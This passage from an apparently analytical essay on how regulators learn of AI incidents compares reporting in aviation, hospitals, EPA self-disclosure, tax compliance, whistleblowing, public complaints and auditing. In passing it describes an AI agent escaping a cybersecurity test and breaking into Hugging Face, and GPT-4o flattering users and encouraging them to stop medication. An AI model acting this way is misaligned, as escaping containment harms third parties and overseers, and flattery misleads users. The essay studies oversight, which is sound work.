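A prosecutor nevertheless charged a trainee controller, the trainee's coach and an assistant. In August 2001 a court fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each and acquitted the assistant. An appeal court found all three guilty in 2002 but imposed no punishment, according to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022). The article also reports, without giving a source, that controllers' incident reports dropped by 50% during the proceedings.

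That figure has circulated for more than twenty years. In a Flight International report on a European workshop, Moxon attributed it to Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic control. A 2004 editorial in the same magazine attributed it to LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation where the three controllers worked. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) repeats it in an account of a talk by LVNL's safety manager. Every version with an identifiable origin seems to come from LVNL.

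The *Safety Evolution Guide*, which the trade association CANSO published to share LVNL's methods, gives yearly counts of reported incidents caused by air traffic control. LVNL recorded 45 in 2000, 36 in 2001, 26 in 2002, 27 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. The largest fall, from 45 to 26, is 19 reports, or 42%. If the true rate had stayed the same, two given years would differ by at least this much about 3% of the time. But comparing the highest and lowest of five years makes a large gap easier to find, and without figures from before 2000 nobody can tell whether 45 was normal.

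The timing doesn't quite fit LVNL's account either. LVNL (2024) writes that reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002, but most of the fall came before the appeal court heard the case that September. The charges and the first trial are more likely causes. The recovery is even harder to explain, because reports were back at 45 in 2004, two years before the law protected Dutch reporters. Perhaps the talks that LVNL and the airline KLM held with officials and members of parliament had reassured the controllers, or perhaps there were more incidents.

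LVNL was also an interested party. It objected to the prosecution and used the fall in reports to argue for a change in the law. The prosecutor, Astrid Nienhuis, still considers the prosecution necessary because LVNL had been trying to keep the police and the courts out of its affairs.

Two pieces of evidence do support LVNL. The Public Prosecution Service recounts that controllers openly refused to file reports, with some reasoning, "I'm not going to write myself a ticket". The head of safety at Eurocontrol also saw no similar drop across Europe, which points to a Dutch cause, although Eurocontrol's reporting system was then very new. The prosecution probably did make controllers report less, but how much less is uncertain, because "halved" generously rounds up a drop in a small number of reports.

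A Danish example shows how much the interpretation of a fall in reports depends on what the reader expects. Reports of private pilots straying onto runways in Denmark fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006, and Christensen presents this as an improvement in safety after a campaign. The Dutch fall was much smaller, yet everybody takes it as a sign that incidents were going unreported. Both interpretations may be correct, but the counts don't prove either one.

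Relations between LVNL and the prosecutors have since improved. LVNL itself now phones the prosecutor after a serious incident, and the two sides discuss cases with the aviation industry four times a year. As of 2024, prosecutors had not brought a case in commercial aviation for more than ten years.

### How much goes unreported

A better test of a reporting system is to find the events independently and then check how many were reported. Aviation does very well on one such test. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. But bird strikes are hard to overlook and rarely anyone's fault.

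Medicine does far worse than aviation. The inspector general's 2025 study of American hospitals found that they had missed about half of the harm to Medicare patients. The office's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), used a similar method and found that staff had reported 14% of harm events internally. The two results don't show a trend, because the 2025 study also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other kinds of surveillance.

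*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) compared methods of detecting adverse events. With the Global Trigger Tool, reviewers scan a patient's chart for clues, such as an order for an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. When they find one, they read more closely to see whether the care harmed the patient, and a doctor checks their conclusion. In the records of 795 patients at three hospitals, the tool found 354 of the 393 events that any method detected, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had found four.

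A reporting rate of 1% is less scandalous than it sounds, because the tool counts all harm from medical care, including harm that nobody could have prevented. A nurse who thinks incident reports are for things that went wrong might reasonably not file one for a known complication of surgery.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had estimated the share of adverse drug reactions that never reached the authorities. The median was 94%. For serious reactions, it was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals. The studies differed in how they found reactions and which ones they counted, so the median is only a rough guide to any one country.

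A regulator can still discover a common reaction this way, since only a few doctors need to report it. If each case has a 6% chance of being reported, 1,000 cases should produce about 60 reports, but ten cases have a 54% chance of producing none.

### Why protection is not enough

Fear of punishment is unlikely to explain most of the missing drug reports. A doctor who reports a bad reaction to a correctly prescribed drug is not admitting a mistake. In the United States, a 2005 federal law also gives hospital staff some protection by keeping reports to patient safety organisations confidential and largely out of court.

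The 2012 hospital study gives a rough limit on how much more protection could increase reporting. Staff did not consider about 60% of all the events reportable. Another quarter were events of a kind they usually reported but this time did not. If fear were the only reason for that quarter, and a promise of immunity removed it entirely, the share reported would rise from 14% to about 40%. It could rise further only if fear had also influenced what staff considered reportable.

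Doctors and nurses also give more ordinary reasons than fear for not reporting incidents. Evans, Berry and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia for *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006). Both groups cited lack of feedback most often, with 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses agreeing that it discouraged them. More than half of the doctors thought the form took too long, and nearly half of the nurses said they forgot to report when the ward was busy. Respondents may have given these reasons instead of admitting to fear, but a hospital could fix several of these problems without any change in the law.

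Embarrassment can also discourage reporting. Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*, a paper prepared during the Dutch debate on protecting reporters, points out that senior professionals such as pilots and surgeons find it hard to admit a lapse even when it caused no harm. Hudson also describes a petrochemical company where reports of near misses focused on faulty equipment, while actual accidents more often had organisational causes. The interpretation was that workers reported only what they thought the company could fix. A regulator that relied on those reports would have had a misleading picture of the danger, despite receiving plenty of them.

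This affects pilots too. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 captains at European airlines, who mostly liked the idea of protecting people who make honest mistakes. But the researchers concluded that the idea had not yet increased reporting as much as it could, and recommended that airlines explain it better.

### Individual and corporate reporters

An AI developer could copy the hospital's remedies by giving its engineers a shorter reporting form, time to fill it in and news of what happened next. Those steps would probably improve what the company knows about its own failures. The company would decide separately what to tell a regulator, and aviation and medicine offer much less evidence about that decision.

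NASA notes that ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses. A pilot who reports a confusing approach may have to fly it again next week, and could die with the passengers if it went wrong. A nurse has a duty of care and can see the patient. For both, the main risks of reporting are personal, such as losing a licence or a job, and regulators and employers can remove most of those risks by promising not to act against them.

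A company that reports a failure faces other risks, even if the regulator waives its fine. The report may help a competitor, alarm shareholders or support a customer's lawsuit. The company's managers also don't usually share the physical danger, since a faulty dosing tool harms patients in hospitals the managers may never have visited.

In the Dutch case, LVNL wanted the reports and its controllers refused to write them. At an AI developer, the engineers may be willing to record what an agent did, while the company decides not to send the records to anyone. Protecting the engineers from punishment would then give the company more records without giving the regulator more information, unless the engineers could report to the regulator directly.

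Removing names would also work less well for AI. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. A report that an agent had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into a company that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the news. A small developer whose incident resembled several others would be easier to conceal.

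Like AI companies, airlines have competitors and shareholders, yet they forward more than 100,000 reports a year to NASA. This is an encouraging precedent, but most of those reports began as employees' accounts of everyday slips or hazards, and NASA removes the details that identify people. AI companies might share routine failures on similar terms, but they would be much less willing to forward a report that they had ignored warnings about their own monitoring.

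The exclusions in ASRS also limit its value as a precedent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that few reporting systems try both to learn from failures and to hold people accountable, because fear of penalties discourages the reports needed for learning. American aviation separates the two, with ASRS collecting near misses and minor violations while accidents go to investigators who don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Most of the new AI laws cover serious harm and require little or no reporting of anything less. A reporting system for AI modelled on ASRS, as some researchers have proposed, could collect many of the smaller failures that those laws leave out. But if it kept the same exclusions, it might not protect a report about the Hugging Face breach, since breaking into another company's computers can be a crime.

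## Self-reporting to environmental and tax authorities

American environmental law provides more direct evidence on companies than aviation or medicine does. Thousands of companies have told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about their own violations in exchange for lower penalties. Tax authorities deal mostly with individuals, but they can find out what people left off their returns by auditing a random sample.

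### What the EPA offers

The EPA introduced its audit policy in 1995, after cases like that of the Coors brewery had given companies a reason not to inspect themselves closely. An EPA penalty usually has two parts, one based on the "gravity" of the violation and the other on what the company saved by breaking the rule. Under the policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit and reports it can avoid the whole gravity part. A company that reports a violation it found by accident can avoid 75% of that part. The agency may still recover the savings in both cases. If the violation was a crime, the agency won't recommend prosecuting a company that meets the policy's conditions.

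The company must report a violation in writing within 21 days and normally fix it within 60. The 21 days start when any employee has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't delay the deadline by waiting for a final internal report. The company must also report the violation before the EPA would probably have found it. It gets no discount for problems found by monitoring that the law already required. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm and repeats of a similar violation at the same facility within three years.

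Companies still need some trust in the EPA to use the policy. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, point out that the policy is only a guideline for officials and contains no enforceable promise to reduce a fine. It also doesn't stop private groups from suing over pollution that a company has admitted.

More than 10,000 organisations have accepted the offer, disclosing violations at nearly 28,000 facilities since 1995, according to the National Law Review. In the 2025 fiscal year, EPA processed 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities, according to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*.

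### Why most disclosures concerned paperwork

The EPA has pointed to numbers like these as proof that the policy works. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with the violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement in the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but only 17.0% of those the EPA found.

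The telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities. In 511 of the violations, it had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. In the other 89, it had no plan for dealing with diesel spills.

Paperwork can matter a great deal. Firefighters, for example, need to know which chemicals are in a burning building. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared the fines the EPA proposed before any discount. These averaged $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in the agency's ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in cases that went to court. Disclosed violations had lower average fines than administrative ones under almost every law, so a different mix of laws explains the gap only partly, if at all.

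Companies disclosed only about 290 violations that concerned something other than reporting or record-keeping, while ordinary enforcement found nearly 14,000 such violations. But inspectors choose where to look, so their cases are not a random sample of all violations. Companies may also have found serious problems and fixed them without telling anyone.

The way the EPA calculates its discount could explain much of the pattern. Suppose that a company can avoid the whole gravity part by reporting, and that it cares only about the average cost. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that it should then report if

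gravity part ÷ total fine > chance that the EPA won't find the violation

GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while the gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. It would gain by reporting even if it thought the EPA had only a 3% chance of finding out. But if a factory saved so much by not replacing a filter that the savings make up half of its fine, it gains by reporting only if the EPA has more than a 50% chance of catching it. The size of the fine makes no difference, because doubling it doubles the cost of both reporting and staying silent.

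Paperwork violations may also be cheaper to find than leaks, and admitting one is less likely to lead to a private lawsuit. Or companies may have disclosed minor violations to distract from serious ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico could not tell from their data which explanation mattered most.

The pattern seems to have lasted. According to the National Law Review, about 55% of disclosed violations still fall under the law behind most of the early disclosures, which requires companies to tell local authorities about hazardous chemicals. An AI regulator that offered a similar discount might receive hundreds of reports about late safety documents and very few about agents that had escaped from a test.

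### Which companies come forward

*Turning Themselves In* (Short and Toffel, 2005) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if authorities had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Larger facilities and those that an EPA initiative had singled out for closer scrutiny also disclosed more. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (Stafford, 2007), on hazardous waste, likewise found more disclosure among facilities that inspectors visited often.

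This fits the idea that companies report their own violations when they expect to be caught, but fear may not be the only reason. A company can also learn from an inspection about a rule it didn't know, or its environmental manager can use the inspection to argue for a bigger budget.

Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self policing and the environment*, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase disclosure, and concluded that regulators can do relatively little to encourage it. The study compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had not used the policy but whose violations had come to light in the same period. Companies in the second group had been caught, so they had probably been inspected more often than an ordinary company, which would make an effect of inspections hard to detect even if there was one. For this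 reason, the two studies that found an effect seem more convincing, though neither assigned inspections at random.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* reports that the number of civil court cases the EPA concluded in 2025 was a historic low, and that penalties in its more numerous administrative cases were much lighter. (The group campaigns for stronger environmental protection.) This may provide another test of whether companies disclose because they fear enforcement. If they do, disclosures should fall over the next few years, unless the EPA's efforts to encourage them offset this.

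Short and Toffel also found some evidence that companies disclosed more violations in states whose laws gave them immunity from penalties, but no evidence that they disclosed more in states whose laws only kept their audit documents out of court. A company that reports a violation has already revealed it, so keeping the documents out of court may do little for the company.

Keeping audits secret could still encourage a company to look for problems and fix them quietly. Guerrero and Innes studied pollution by industry and state from 1989 to 2003 and found that audit secrecy and limited immunity both tended to reduce pollution. Sweeping immunity increased it, apparently because companies that expected forgiveness had less reason to prevent violations. The two studies suggest that a rule can make companies cleaner without giving the regulator more information. A law that kept AI safety audits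 secret might likewise lead developers to fix more faults while leaving the public and the regulator no better informed.

### Whether disclosers do better afterwards

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) tested whether companies that disclose violations police themselves better. It compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with more than 19,000 that had not, matched by industry and by their record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years.

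After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than one would otherwise expect, or about one fewer every three years at an average facility. Inspections fell by 17%, or about one fewer every 12 years for a facility that expected a visit every two years.

The improvement came mainly from facilities with clean records. Among those with no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before it, both releases and inspections fell by 23%. Facilities with worse records showed no clear change in either. The difference between the groups was clearer for inspections (p = 0.02) than for releases (p = 0.06). Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the published version, also finds that disclosers improved and that regulators moved enforcement away from them.

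The matching makes this evidence stronger than a simple comparison would, and the two groups had shown similar trends in releases before the disclosures. But a new manager who cares about safety might both disclose old violations and repair the valves, in which case the disclosure would not have caused the improvement. Facilities also report their own toxic releases, so a plant could appear cleaner by reporting less, although it would be odd for one that had just admitted a violation to start hiding accidents.

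Stafford also found that disclosers received fewer inspections, but that facilities with poor records benefited most, whereas Toffel and Short found that those with good records did. Toffel and Short studied air pollution inspections and Stafford studied hazardous waste, so different officials may have treated disclosers differently. If Stafford's result is typical, a company with a poor record could disclose a minor violation, such as unlabelled batteries, to reduce inspections that might find a serious one, such as leaking pipes.

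Companies disclose a violation partly because inspectors might find it first. Inspecting a company less often after it discloses therefore gives it less reason to disclose the next violation, even when it deserves fewer inspections.

### Income that somebody else reports

Tax authorities face a similar problem with every return, because people would rather not pay tax on the income they are asked to declare. For much of that income, the authorities also have another source, because employers report the wages they pay and banks report the interest.

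Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much difference this makes. They worked with the Danish tax authority on an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters to some people in both halves, warning them that they would certainly be audited or that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

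The auditors found that people failed to declare about 42% of the income that nobody else reported, but only 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party reported. Overall evasion was low because third parties reported about 95% of all income. Personal characteristics such as age and sex explained much less of the evasion than whether a person had income that nobody else reported.

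Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income. Neither changed how much of their third-party-reported income they declared, presumably because they were already declaring nearly all of it.

Danes trust their public institutions more than people in most countries do, yet they still failed to report much of the income that the tax authority could not easily check. Trust clearly did not replace a second source of information about income, though people might have left out even more under a less trusted authority.

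The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) finds much the same pattern. Its *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) divides individuals' income by how much the agency hears about it from others:

| What others tell the IRS | Examples | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| The payer reports the income and withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
| The payer reports most of the income but withholds no tax | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
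| Others report some of it | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Others report little or nothing | Income of people running their own business | 55% |

These estimates include an allowance for income that auditors probably missed, so the highest figure depends partly on a statistical model. In 2024 the IRS projected a total tax gap of $696 billion for 2022, largely by applying the older compliance rates to newer income data.

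Unlike the Danish figures, the American ones do not come from an experiment. People who run a business differ from people with salaries, and they can make honest mistakes about which expenses to deduct. When employers withhold tax, they also hand it over in advance, as well as informing the IRS. But neither the 6% nor the 55% figure involves withholding, and the gap between them is hard to explain without the difference in information.

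A second source of information reduces the need for trust because it makes staying silent riskier. A higher chance of detection had the same effect in the earlier model of a firm's decision to report. An employee whose employer has already reported the wages hardly needs to trust the tax authority, because the authority has the figure.

The second source must be somewhat independent of the taxpayer, though. An employer and employee could agree to hide part of a salary and share the tax they saved. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) argues that this is difficult in a large firm, because any of its many employees could reveal the scheme. A cash payment to a builder involves only two people, and both may prefer to hide it.

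### People who admit past evasion

Using the EPA's policy is more like applying for a tax amnesty than filing an ordinary tax return. A company that uses the policy admits to a violation, whereas a taxpayer who declares all of this year's income has done nothing wrong.

In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS agreed to give the US government details of about 4,450 accounts held by American clients. That year the IRS also offered reduced penalties to people who disclosed secret foreign accounts. By 2018, when the IRS announced the end of the programme, more than 56,000 taxpayers had come forward and paid $11.1 billion in tax, interest and penalties.

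Far more people came forward than UBS was due to name, and many had presumably realised their own bank might be next. The IRS did not randomly assign the threat, so nobody can say how many would have accepted the same terms without it. Disclosures peaked at about 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600 in 2017. Most hidden accounts may have become known by then, or the remaining holders may have decided they were safe.

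### What happens when a regulator shows trust

In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) asked managers of Australian nursing homes whether government inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. They compared the answers with how well the homes later met standards of care. Homes whose managers felt trusted improved more.

This finding is based on measured behaviour, which makes it more valuable than a survey of intentions. But the managers reported whether inspectors trusted them, while a regulator that asks for reports needs managers to trust that inspectors will keep a promise. The two kinds of trust may well go together, since a manager who feels respected has less reason to expect a trap. Inspectors may also have correctly sensed which managers were about to improve, in which case their trust did not cause the improvement.

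The study measured compliance, which inspectors checked by visiting the homes, so a home could improve its care without ever disclosing a failure voluntarily. Even a home that trusted its inspectors completely might have had nothing to gain from telling them about a fall they would never otherwise discover.

### Trust and power in 44 countries

In *Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance across 44 Nations*, Batrancea and colleagues (2019) asked 14,509 people to imagine paying tax in an invented country. The descriptions they read varied in whether the country's authorities were trustworthy and in how well those authorities could detect and punish evasion.

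People said they would pay more of their tax when the authorities were trustworthy and when the authorities were powerful. Trust mostly increased their willingness to pay voluntarily, while power increased their feeling of having to pay. Each made less difference when the other was already high, so trust and power could partly replace each other. This agrees with the model of reporting.

The same pattern across 44 countries is impressive, but the participants were promising honesty to an imaginary government, with no tax to pay and no risk of a fine. They may also have guessed that the story about a fair and friendly authority was meant to make them cooperative.

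Appeals to real taxpayers have had less success. *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) examined an experiment in which the state of Minnesota sent people letters. One described the public services that taxes pay for, and another said that most people pay honestly. Neither had much effect on what people reported. A letter is a weak way of building trust, so this result does not refute the idea that trust matters, but it does show that real behaviour can change much less than survey answers suggest.

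### When an audit makes people less honest

Audits usually raise later compliance, as they did in Denmark, but they can lower it. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2020) studied about 7,500 self-employed Americans. Those whom auditors charged additional tax reported 64% more taxable income the next year than they would have without the audit, while those who owed nothing more reported about 15% less.

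Honest people may resent being treated as suspects in an audit, as the cooperation school would expect. But the second group also includes people whose evasion the auditor missed, and they may have learned that they could evade more without being caught. Others may have thought a second audit was unlikely so soon after the first. Only resentment has much to do with trust, and the tax records do not show which reason mattered most.

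The IRS also chose these taxpayers for audit because something about their returns attracted its attention, so the researchers had to estimate what each would have reported without an audit. This is difficult when business income varies from year to year. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) had the advantage of using random audits in the United Kingdom, covering more than 53,000 returns. Audits raised reported tax for at least five years. The increase came only from people whose returns had contained errors, and those with correct returns did not become noticeably less honest.

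The British evidence is probably the better guide to the average effect, because people were chosen for audit at random. The researchers argue that an audit gives the authority information about a person's income, which makes a sudden drop in reported income harder to explain in later years. The audit can therefore serve as a second source for checking that person's returns for years afterward, an explanation that doesn't depend on fear or gratitude.

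### Whether to begin with persuasion

These findings bear on a long-running debate between two schools of regulation. The deterrence school holds that companies break rules when it is profitable, so regulators should inspect often and punish reliably. The cooperation school holds that most companies want to comply but may not know how, and that treating them as criminals makes them defensive. Earnhart and Glicksman (2015) note that few studies have tested the two approaches against each other.

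There is good evidence that inspections deter pollution. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that American plants cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection. The nursing home study shows that the manner of an inspection may matter too, and inspectors can visit often and still be polite.

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes that regulators use both persuasion and penalties, starting with advice and persuasion. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves to warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and finally it can take away the company's licence. It returns to persuasion once the company cooperates. The book presents these steps as a pyramid because the regulator should need the milder ones far more often than the severe ones. The threat of severe steps still has to be believable, since it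 gives companies a reason to respond to the mild ones.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 firms have broken a rule, and that a warning costs the regulator 1 unit of its budget and a formal case costs 10. If the regulator warns every firm first and 80 comply, it spends 300 units, including formal cases against the other 20, compared with 1,000 for bringing formal cases against all 100. If only 20 comply, it spends 900, which is still less, but 80 violations go on for longer. The deterrence school would add that more firms might break the rule if they knew a first offence would bring only a warning. That risk may be acceptable when the offence is filing a safety document late, but it is much less acceptable when the first offence could be an AI agent attacking a hospital.

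The EPA's audit policy already works a little like the pyramid, because it is lenient towards a first violation that a company admits but excludes repeat offenders. Toffel and Short also see responsive regulation in the behavior of inspectors, who reduced their scrutiny of disclosers with clean records and kept watching the others.

But a regulator can only escalate against violations it knows about. A factory that ignores a warning about a leaking pipe will be fined when the inspector returns, but a factory that never reported the leak stays at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid with the honest firms. An AI developer that kept its incidents to itself would stay there too, and the regulator would not discover them by being patient.

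## Ways to learn of incidents when the overseen stay silent

A regulator that hears nothing from a developer can turn to other people who know about an incident, such as employees or victims. It can also require the developer to keep records and show them to outsiders, or it can make reporting less risky. All these methods depend on somebody's cooperation, though often not the developer's.

### Employees who report their employer

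A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger at their own workplace. This bypasses managers who keep quiet and requires little of the regulator, but someone who knows about the incident has to risk their career. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the law would have been little help, because ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are legal.

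California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Any employee of a frontier developer may report a violation of the law to the authorities, including a failure to report a critical safety incident, and the developer may not retaliate against an employee who had reasonable cause to believe the report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that if a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only reports from "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also meet SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk, which, read literally, excludes one expected to kill 49 people instead of more than 50.

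Suppose an OpenAI engineer had told the attorney general about the Hugging Face breach before the company announced its role. California officials later decided that the company had no duty to report the breach, so the engineer would not have been exposing a violation of that duty. The engineer might still have been protected for reasonably believing that the duty existed, but few people would want to risk their job on that argument.

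SB 53 also does not protect contractors from retaliation, though developers often hire them to attack models in tests and evaluate their safety. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. A dismissed employee can also sue for damages, which may worry the company more than the fine.

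Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can raise concerns anonymously. An employee who raises a concern gets monthly updates, and the board hears about the reports every quarter. This helps a company's leaders learn of problems that a manager hides from them, but it doesn't help the state if the leaders hide those problems.

In the EU, anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models can report directly to the regulator, the AI Office, through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can remain anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Office must confirm receipt within seven working days and normally give feedback within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people, including contractors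 and suppliers, from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, although some member states may be slow to apply this protection, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Anonymity protects people less when only a few of them know about an incident, because the company can guess who reported it.

US Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a federal law that would protect AI employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger breaks no law and falls far short of catastrophe. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both proposals were pending in August 2026.

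Whoever receives a report also has to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that an official who hears that a model can help build a biological weapon must be able to test whether that is true. California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert for this purpose.

### Reports from victims

A victim can report an incident even if everyone at the developer stays silent. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. But victims have to notice the harm, connect it to AI, and find an authority that will take the complaint.

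In the EU, any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but must give a name and contact details. Complaints must concern systems that the AI Office supervises directly. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, these are mainly systems built by the developer of the underlying model, or built into very large online platforms and search engines. A complaint about a hospital dosing tool that a small firm built on another company's model would normally go to a national authority.

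The tool also excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model developers, including the duty to report serious incidents. A victim therefore can't use it to complain that a developer hid an incident. Companies that build products on a developer's model can make that complaint through a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They may hesitate to use it, because they depend on the developer they would be accusing.

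Most people don't take complaints about a product to the government. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had problems with products told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency. If AI users do the same, companies will receive most complaints and can decide whether to pass them on. China requires AI companies to set up channels for users' reports, which makes complaining easier, but the complaints still go to the company.

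### Adding up reports from the public

A single complaint often proves little, as when a device wrongly gives a patient an 80% chance of disease. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting many complaints about one AI system and looking for patterns. Anyone the system affects can report a bad experience at any time. An administrator decides in advance what pattern would lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier model version, and combines the reports as they arrive.

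In a hypothetical example, kidney patients make up 10% of the patients for whom hospitals use a dosing tool, but six of the first 20 complaints concern them. If complaints were equally likely for every patient, six or more of the 20 would concern kidney patients about 1% of the time. An administrator who checked after every complaint would eventually see a result this unlikely even if the tool were fair. The researchers therefore use a sequential test, which limits the chance of a false alarm however often the administrator checks.

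The test also needs an assumption about who complains. If clinicians were three times as likely to report an error when the patient had kidney disease, a quarter of the complaints would be about kidney patients even if the tool made errors equally often for everyone. The administrator has to assume that reporting rates don't differ by more than a certain amount, or check some cases independently.

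American vaccine monitoring already works much like this. Early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation (myocarditis). Later analysis of reports in the national database showed that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Researchers have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from them.

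In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging them to stop taking medication. These public complaints led OpenAI to reverse the update about a week later. The complaints spread quickly because the problem affected users of all kinds and was easy to show in a funny or shocking post. Complaints about a flaw that harmed only a small group, such as kidney patients, would probably not have spread so widely.

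The scheme's strengths and weaknesses depend on who runs it. A developer can examine and fix its own system but can also ignore or hide the results. A hospital can warn its staff and put pressure on its supplier. A nonprofit is more independent but has little information beyond the complaints and often no lasting funding. All of them must deal with false reports and with people who never hear that they can report. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so nobody yet knows how many people would take part.

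### Records that a company must keep and publish

When an incident comes to light, investigators need records from before anyone knew there was a problem. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer documents when they fear lawsuits. GovAI wants the law to specify what data frontier developers must preserve, which would make it harder for them to keep fewer records without breaking a clear rule.

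Article 19 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months, once the postponed rules apply. A log kept for six months could show what a dosing tool recommended for a patient who bled last week, but it might have been deleted by the time a job applicant discovers a pattern of discrimination two years later. Longer storage costs money and gives hackers more private data to steal, so the right period depends on how long a harm usually takes to appear.

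Regulators don't learn of an incident just because a company keeps a record of it. A duty to publish certain documents helps more, because outsiders can see when one is missing. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of "loss of control", and might have violated SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group didn't need a leak from an insider to notice. Outsiders can't check for missing incident reports in the same way, because they don't know how many there should be.

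### Auditors and who pays them

An auditor can look for incidents that a company has missed or hidden. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to a more lenient one the following year.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat already required many factories to hire an environmental auditor every year. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a major air pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

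The researchers worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

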